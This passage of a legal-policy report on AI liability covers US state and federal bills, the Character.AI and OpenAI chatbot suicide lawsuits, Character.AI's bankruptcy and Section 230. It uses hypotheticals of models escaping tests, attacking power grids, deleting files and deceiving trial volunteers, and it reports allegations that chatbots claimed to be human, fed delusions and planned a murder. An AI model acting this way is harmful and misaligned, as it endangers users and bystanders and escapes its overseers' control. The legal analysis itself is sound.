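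| California SB 53 (2025) | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules | Attorney General | None | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules | Attorney General | None | None | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Penalties for breaking disclosure and audit rules | Attorney General | None | None | Signed July 2026, in force January 2027 |

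### Strict liability in Rhode Island

In early 2025, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson of Rhode Island introduced the bill closest to Weil's proposal, as S 358 in the state Senate and H 5224 in the House. The bill used SB 1047's size thresholds, so it applied only to the largest models and to heavily retrained versions of them.

The House text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would make a developer strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using its model if two conditions were met. First, the model must have done something that would be negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime if an adult human had done it. Second, neither the user nor any company that had modified the model can have intended that conduct or been reasonably able to anticipate it.

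Many wrongs depend on a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive, which is a difficult requirement to apply to a computer program. The bill would have required courts to presume that the model had the relevant state of mind if a person acting the same way would have had it. A developer could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

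In Weil's clinical-trial example, the users were the companies running the trial, not the hundred volunteers. Deceiving and coercing people into a trial would be wrongful if a person did it, so if the companies could not have anticipated this, the volunteers could recover their $10 million from the developer without proving that it had been careless. But the bill did not provide punitive damages for the $2 billion catastrophic risk that the system had revealed, and it did not require insurance, so it contained only one of Weil's three main elements.

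The bill also left out misuse. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the user would have intended the harm, so the victims would have to prove negligence. Gu said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms".

Because of the condition about what users could anticipate, strict liability covers less as people learn how AI agents tend to misbehave. If everyone knew that coding agents sometimes delete other people's files, a developer whose agent did so could argue that the user should have expected it, even if the user had taken every sensible precaution.

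### A human standard for the model

The Rhode Island bill would have made a developer liable however careful it had been, but only if the victim showed that the model had behaved worse than the law allows a person to behave. This is close to vicarious liability. The bill avoided one of the problems Ramakrishnan sees in that approach, because victims would not have had to show that the wrong was part of the agent's job. A stranger defrauded by an agent sent to buy party supplies could therefore have brought a claim, but it might still have failed, because the bill covered only the kinds of harm that ordinary negligence law recognises, and purely financial loss often isn't one of them.

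The bill gave developers two defences against strict liability. A developer could prove that its model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, or that the model had merely performed worse than its user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. For example, a developer would have a defence if its medical model missed a tumour that most doctors would also have missed.

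These defences did little to weaken victims' claims, since a plaintiff already had to prove that the model's conduct would be wrongful in a person. They probably reassured legislators more than they protected developers. The human standard may become a bigger problem as models improve, because a model would only have to do as well as a person, even if it could easily have noticed a danger that no person would see.

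### Weil's part in the bill, and what happened to it

The Rhode Island General Assembly's announcement, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), quotes Weil calling the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". It also makes Weil's argument that victims will struggle to prove a developer was negligent.

Weil seems to have done more than endorse the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that Weil worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on bills to increase developers' liability. This is much better evidence of a link between the funded scholarship and a bill than anything in the history of SB 1047, although Munis does not say what Weil contributed.

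Rhode Island's S 358 did not become law. In March 2025 a Senate committee recommended holding it for further study, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 358*. BillTrack50 lists nine sponsors, all Democrats. Democrats also control the legislature, so partisan opposition alone can't explain why the bill stalled.

### New York and the second Rhode Island bill

In June 2025 Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a nearly identical bill, A 8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The main difference is that A 8833 has no separate rule for retrained models, so a company that retrains someone else's model never becomes its developer, however much it spends. The shared wording suggests that the two bills have a common source, which would fit Munis's account of Weil's work in both states. BillTrack50 still listed A 8833 as in committee in January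 2026.

Carson introduced a new bill in February 2026, H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It is broader in most respects, with no size threshold and protection that also covers people using the AI system. It also fixes the problem of the careful user, because a developer now avoids liability only if the user or a company that modified the system intended the harm or negligently caused it.

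But H 8052 also turns the two defences into complete ones, which would defeat claims under existing law as well as under the bill. This could leave some victims worse off than they are today. In Ramakrishnan's poisonous mushroom example, where a chatbot relies on a faulty database from its developer, the victim can now sue the developer for negligence. Under H 8052, even a careless developer could defeat that claim by proving that the chatbot had relied on the database as a reasonable person would. It is uncertain whether the defences would have this effect, because they refer to a "covered model", a term that the 2026 bill no longer defines.

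Testifying against H 8052 for the technology trade association TechNet, Gilrein (2026) argued that strict liability would make Rhode Island a national outlier and remove the incentive to invest in safety. The second claim is wrong for any company that can pay for the harm it causes, as Shavell's model shows. TechNet's objection about open-source software is stronger. The bill counts anyone who retrains a model as a developer, so a student who adapted a free model for a class project could be strictly liable for harm the model caused.

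The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which appeared the same month, would let people sue AI developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. It would do less than the Rhode Island bills for someone harmed by a model with no identifiable defect, but it would largely settle whether product liability applies to AI software.

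### Protection for certified developers in California

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a way to reduce liability. Private bodies would certify developers, much as in Ball's private governance proposal. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes the protection for certified developers as a legal presumption in civil suits. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to consider whether certification could also give them an affirmative defence.

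An affirmative defence could end a lawsuit even if the developer had been careless. If the presumption was only that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, it would add much less protection, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, as the bill's source. In support of the bill, McNerney told an Assembly committee that independent experts and academics would write the standards and could adapt them as the technology changed. Legal protection, he argued, would give developers a reason to accept this scrutiny without a law requiring it.

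The bill no longer included the protection by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That version would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards, one for legal compliance and one more demanding. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, as one would expect when it no longer offered developers much.

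Newsom signed a still weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the commission and its two levels of standard. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

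SB 813 makes an auditor's assessment of an AI system under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from that system. A jury could probably have heard about such an audit anyway, so the clause mainly stops a developer from arguing that a good audit settles the case. That is sensible, but Leicht warned that companies would join Ball's scheme only if they feared the courts, and the law gives even those companies little protection for joining.

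Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme for the same kind of organisation in 2026, but without the legal protection that was once central to the idea in California.

### The Illinois shield

Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, filed in Illinois in February 2026, would have gone much further than SB 813. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

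To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the developer's procedures, and the bill set no minimum standard for them. A developer could skip these steps for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

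The shield would have protected careless developers only after the worst disasters. Suppose a developer published its documents but carelessly released a model that attacked a power grid on its own. The developer could owe $900 million if the attack did $900 million of damage, but would owe nothing if it did $2 billion. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $2 billion to $900 million would therefore cost the developer $900 million in liability, plus the price of the safeguard.

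SB 3444 does almost the reverse of Weil's proposal, which charges developers most for the largest risks. Weil told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University and a LawAI research affiliate, said that proving intent would be very hard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time".

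The largest developers could pay $1 billion many times over, so liability for such enormous losses could deter them, even if it may not deter a small start-up that would be bankrupt anyway. The nuclear industry's liability cap comes with compulsory insurance and a regulator that can close plants, and SB 3444 included neither.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 and said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

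In May 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's safe harbour, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped coordinate safety rules across the country, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for approval.

This explanation is hard to accept. The sponsor of SB 3444 had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The safety protocol and the report were only conditions for receiving the shield, so a developer that published neither would have broken no rule. Without the shield, the bill contained almost nothing to support. OpenAI's reversal still helped the bill's opponents, because the shield lost its best-known backer.

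On 22 May the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, which decides which bills move forward, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a competing bill, SB 315, which became law in July.

### What the new laws do to private lawsuits

Of the laws the states enacted, California's AB 316 deals most directly with private lawsuits. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

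The law removes one defence but doesn't impose strict liability. If a model escapes from a test and damages computers elsewhere, its developer can't argue that the model acted on its own. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the escape or that someone else was at fault. Developers in California can therefore still make the argument that worries Weil, that nobody knew how to predict or prevent the model's behaviour.

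SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopts disclosure requirements similar to those in SB 1047. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, but employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue.

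New York's RAISE Act relies on similar duties. Bores sponsored both this disclosure bill and the strict liability bill, but only the disclosure bill passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*. The legislature had approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul agreed to sign only with amendments that cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Here too, only the state can enforce the safety rules.

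Illinois used the same lower figures in SB 315 but also required outside audits. Legislators had dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after industry objected. Anthropic's support for SB 315 marked a change from 2024, when the company asked California to rely mainly on deterrence. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and the power to block unsafe releases.

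The penalties are too small to make a developer pay for catastrophic risk. A $1 million penalty is 0.05% of the $2 billion expected harm in Weil's clinical-trial example. SB 1047's penalties, which grew with the cost of training, could have been many times larger.

Ordinary lawsuits may matter more. Illinois's SB 315 creates no private right of action, but it does not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. A victim can therefore still sue for negligence and use the developer's published framework as evidence, as with SB 1047's safety protocols. A developer that ignored its own framework would also have broken the law, which strengthens the victim's case.

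Developers can reduce this risk by promising less in their frameworks. The Illinois audits only partly protect against that, because the auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, and a vague framework is easy to follow.

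## Chatbot death and self-harm lawsuits

The new state laws leave people's existing rights to sue in place. The best-known attempts to use those rights against AI developers are lawsuits over the suicide or self-harm of people who had confided in chatbots. None of them concerns a catastrophe, but they raise questions that the victims of one would also face: whether an AI system is a product, to whom its developer owes a duty of care, and who is responsible when somebody else's choice came between the system and the injury.

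### Megan Garcia's complaint

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters and professionals such as therapists. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who left Google in 2021, founded its maker, Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court.

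In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims could go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the allegations below were still unproven.

Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell exchanged messages with one of the characters moments before his death.

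Much of the complaint concerned the app's design. The characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them block or report indecent content, and until August 2024 it was rated for children aged 12 and over. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised a memory feature that she said builds a psychiatric profile of children.

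Judge Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct also has to target the plaintiff or happen in front of her. Garcia didn't learn of the conversations until after her son's death. This fits Ramakrishnan's observation that people whose only injury is distress often recover nothing.

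### A product, but only in part

Strict product liability requires a product, and the company argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida law doesn't define "product". Courts elsewhere disagree about whether social media platforms are products, but they mostly agree that ideas and words are not. Judges have rejected product liability claims against the makers of video games that allegedly inspired a killing or a stabbing, because the harm came from what the games expressed.

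Judge Conway drew the same distinction. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the missing age checks, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the trial court had treated an app as a product after a crash victim claimed that it had distracted a Lyft driver.

The line will be hard to apply to a chatbot, because designing one largely means training it to produce certain words. Garcia complained that characters talked about sex and suicide and that the company had built them to sound human. A defendant would call the first complaint an objection to expression, but a plaintiff would reply that the company chose how to train the model that produced those words.

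For this reasoning, the court relied on cases about social media and other apps. None of it came from the scholarship on catastrophic AI risk, and the order cites none of those scholars. One of Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center. Lawyers who had spent years suing social media companies brought the product question to court without needing Weil's or Ramakrishnan's theory.

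### Was the output protected speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech. She answered that the company had to explain how its chatbots were like those characters. Games communicate ideas that people chose to express. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has made any expressive choice when a company lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

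The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism is partly fair, because a company that trains a model to talk like a fictional queen has made some creative choices, even if nobody chose each sentence. But the judge postponed the First Amendment question, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

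In a lawsuit over a catastrophe, the speech defence would matter most if a model had explained to someone how to make a weapon, and much less if an AI agent had broken into a power company's computers, since few people would call that speech.

### Google as a defendant

Google had never released Character.AI. After the ruling, it said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia argued on two theories that Google was liable.

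The first theory treated Google as a component maker. A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company played a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders built the underlying model at Google and that Google later supplied the specialised chips it ran on. The judge accepted this, but said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that only publishes research would therefore be fairly safe from liability under this theory.

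The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against Twitter, whose services the terrorist group ISIS used on the same terms as everyone else. Google's cloud services, by contrast, were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had tailored them to the start-up's needs. A cloud provider that knowingly helps run a dangerous frontier model might face the same claim.

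Garcia's case also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry that studying a danger gives plaintiffs evidence. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its chatbot model, LaMDA, and warned that people might read too much meaning into its output. Google then refused to release the model, citing its safety policies. Garcia later used those studies to argue that Google knew what Character Technologies was selling.

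### When the injured person was the user

Under Florida law, a defendant is not liable for someone else's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty. A hospital owes such a duty to a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell, but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Judge Conway found no authority for that argument.

She found a duty under a more general rule. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app's dangers before they released it, so the rule applied to them.

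On causation, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Garcia also said she would have kept her son off the app if she had been properly warned. The defendants wanted her to show that she habitually monitored his technology or read warnings, but the judge knew of no rule that required this in a complaint.

A trial would have been much harder for Garcia. The defendants could have pointed to Sewell's diagnoses and to his therapist's belief that social media was to blame. Jurors would have had to decide whether he would have lived if the app had checked his age or sounded less human, which is impossible to test.

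Sewell's age also helped Garcia, because minors can generally cancel contracts they have made. Companies often rely on the terms that users accept when they sign up, but Garcia cancelled any contract between Sewell and the company, and the judge let her claim for the value of his subscription fees and data go ahead. An adult user would find it harder to get out of the terms.

### How the case ended

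On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as a settlement in principle, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

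The May 2025 ruling is therefore the main legal result, but its force is limited. It is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, made before anyone had tested the evidence, and other courts don't have to follow it. A company can't automatically appeal such a ruling while the case continues, and once the case has settled there is usually nothing left to appeal. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that most cases settle before a judge makes new law, though in this case the judge made a little before the settlement.

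The lawsuits may have had more effect on the product. In October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats and introduced age checks. The company was also under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating chatbots' effects on children, and from senators, who were asking questions. Still, it made the change before any jury had heard a case, which is how Weil hopes liability will work.

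### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. Nolan described the case as ongoing in January 2026.

OpenAI has relied on its terms of use more directly than the defendants in Florida did. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the chatbot for self-harm. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

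The reminders to seek help are the stronger part of this defence because they bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The terms of use are less persuasive because they may not bind a minor, and because a company that forbids using its product for self-harm has presumably foreseen that some people will use it that way.

Plaintiffs have since brought many more cases, including these:

| Filed | Defendant | Who sued, or over what |
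|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Character Technologies | Kentucky, over harm to children |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | A Canadian mother, over her daughter's suicide |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | A man with bipolar disorder, over delusions and self-harm |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Eight states, in separate suits |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Three private plaintiffs or families, one over the death of a 15-year-old |
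| November 2026 | OpenAI | An alleged plan to murder a user's husband |

Kentucky was the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October coordinated their actions and share the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. State suits can continue even if families settle, so they are more likely to produce rulings.

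Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed the three private suits in San Francisco the same week. Several of the newer plaintiffs are adults. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He can't rely on the special protections for minors, so his case depends more on what OpenAI should have done for a vulnerable adult. Suits this recent would not normally have reached trial by December 2026.

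### From one user to a million strangers

The duty that Judge Conway recognised would apply fairly easily to a catastrophe, because it does not depend on any relationship between the developer and the victim. If an escaped computer worm shut down a hospital, the patients could rely on that duty too.

Product status would apply less readily to catastrophic harms. Florida lets bystanders bring strict product liability claims, but an attack that began with a model's written instructions looks like harm from information, and courts seldom treat information as a product. The ruling also does not help people harmed by stolen or in-house models.

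Plaintiffs whose claims survive a motion to dismiss can normally demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that victims can prove carelessness without understanding how a model works. But settlements usually keep that evidence private, so regulators and later victims may never see it.

The chatbot cases are easier to prove than a catastrophe would be in one respect, because a user's account records which model produced which words, and when, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never identify the model. But a chatbot developer can try to blame the user, by pointing to the user's own actions and acceptance of the terms of use. A developer could not blame the victims of an attack on a power grid this way, since they did nothing to cause it and never accepted any terms.

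The developer would blame the attacker instead. The chatbot plaintiffs mostly complain about products that people used roughly as their makers intended, for long, personal conversations. A developer has a much better defence when a criminal hides his purpose and works around the model's safeguards, at least if those safeguards were reasonable.

The closest case so far is reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. A court that reached the merits would have to consider the danger to someone outside the conversation and the user's criminal intent. But the case involves one intended victim. It could not show how courts would handle a million claims at once, or whether a jury could price a disaster that didn't happen, as Weil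 proposes.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

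Character.AI told the court that potential liabilities from lawsuits had contributed to its problems, but its other costs were probably enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing power, about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

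Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the Character.ai app at an auction in December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

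*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block a sale because it might include children's chat histories. The company says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

The injury claims probably won't go to the buyer either. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Claimants would then have to collect from the sale proceeds or any applicable insurance. Bankruptcy also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company.

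Garcia and the four other plaintiffs had agreed to settle nine months before the filing. The outcome of the remaining lawsuits is uncertain. The early court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat them, and in December The News International still described private suits as a problem for the company.

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts. Injured people are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If, hypothetically, $15 million were left for $60 million of unsecured claims, each claimant would get 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would receive $1 million. A single $21 million judgment, the amount Dewayne Johnson finally won in the Roundup case, would equal almost half the cash from both sales.

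This is the judgment-proof problem on a small scale, which makes Garcia's choice to sue Google look wise. Google had paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license the start-up's technology and rehired its founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that the deal left behind only "a shell". No court decided whether that was true. But if a large developer can leave its riskiest products to a start-up with few assets, victims will need a way to hold the developer liable, and Judge Conway's ruling on Google offers two.

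## Federal bills on product liability and Section 230

Character Technologies defended itself against Garcia's lawsuit partly on First Amendment grounds, but by October 2025 it had not raised Section 230, according to Fortune (2025). Section 230 is the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. An expert quoted by Fortune took the omission as a sign that AI companies doubt the defence would work. Whether Section 230 protects AI companies is still unsettled, and several members of Congress have proposed to resolve the question or to create a federal liability law for AI.

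### Whose words are a chatbot's?

If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook, because courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of another person's words. The service loses this protection if it helped to create the content. To decide this, many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

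The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the arguments for and against immunity for chatbots, which write new sentences but learned to do so from other people's. One argument for immunity is that a chatbot writes nothing until a user prompts it, and some courts have protected search engines in similar cases. One man sued Google because a search result wrongly suggested that he had been involved in an indecency case, but he lost because Google had only trimmed and rearranged text from another site. Two trial courts also protected search engines that suggested defamatory search terms.

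One argument against Section 230 immunity is that a model can invent an accusation nobody has made. Even if the model only combines existing facts, its developer may have helped to create the result. Immunity could depend on the product, since a chatbot quoting a web page is more like a search engine than a chatbot writing an essay is.

Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the main drafters of Section 230, said in 2023 that it would not protect AI chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument that year, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*, though these statements don't bind courts.

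The most relevant ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Investors said they had lost money to scammers who used Meta's AI tools to write Facebook advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, but the language the tool added was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements.

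Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who advise media companies, call the first ruling unprecedented because it treats Meta as a possible creator of the advertisements, not just a contributor. A company that created a false advertisement can sometimes be liable without the proof of knowledge that aiding and abetting requires.

The investors still lost in June, when the judge held that a federal securities law barred their state-law claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Other courts don't have to follow the March ruling. In August, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described the treatment of AI-generated output as an issue of first impression. Lawsuits over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, could force a clearer answer, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images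 of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

Section 230 probably matters less for a catastrophe than for defamation. If a model escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawsuit wouldn't be about anything the developer published. A Section 230 defence would be more plausible if a chatbot had given a terrorist instructions for a weapon, especially if it had copied them from someone else's website.

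### Three bills compared

| Bill | Would it help bystanders sue? | Strict liability | Punitive damages | Insurance duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Only by removing a defence | No | No | No | Dead |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Yes, if the system was defective | Yes, for defective systems | Not mentioned | No | Introduced, no further step listed by August 2026 |
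| RISE Act (2025) | No, and it would block some of their claims | No | No | No | In committee, June 2026 |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

### Removing the immunity

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first of these bills, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. Senate, 2023), in June 2023. It would remove Section 230 immunity for any claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the online service. Services would keep their separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

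*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, said the bill would empower Americans harmed by generative AI to sue. That overstates the bill's effect, because the bill creates no new right to sue and no standard of liability. Someone hurt in a cyberattack would still have to prove negligence or a product defect under state law.

The bill goes too far in another respect. If a social network's AI tool corrected the spelling in a user's defamatory post, the network might lose its immunity for the whole post because the conduct involves generative AI, even though the tool added nothing defamatory.

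In late 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that works only if no senator objects. The bill did not pass, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as dead.

### Treating AI systems as products

Hawley's next attempt, with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, was much more ambitious. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced that September, would let people sue the developer of an AI system in federal court on any of four grounds:

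- careless design
- careless failure to provide adequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product
- a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misused it in a foreseeable way

Only the last ground is strict liability, and it would apply even if the developer had no contract with the victim.

The bill would settle whether software is a product and address some of Ramakrishnan's complaints about product liability. His worry that a model's weights have no design in the usual sense would matter less, because the bill defines design to include the choice of training data, training, testing, and any unexpected skills or behaviour that appear in the system. The bill would also let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, without proof of the specific fault.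 This is close to the malfunction rule he proposes.

Weil's objection to product liability would mostly still apply, because a plaintiff who alleges careless design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, which might cover a model that nobody should have released. It does not define a defective condition for strict liability, so a court could apply the alternative-design test there too, and strict liability would then do little to help the victims of a catastrophe.

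### Would the AI LEAD Act cover a catastrophe?

None of the four grounds requires the victim to have used the product. The section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but a bystander whose city lost power after an AI-assisted attack could sue if a defect in the model caused the attack.

The strict liability ground and the design test both apply to the system at the time of "sale or distribution", so they probably wouldn't cover a model that escaped during testing or was stolen from its developer. The bill lets individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue, but not companies, so the power company itself would have to rely on state law, despite the headings.

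The developer of an open model would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Developers know that people strip the safeguards from open models, so many of them could not use this exemption.

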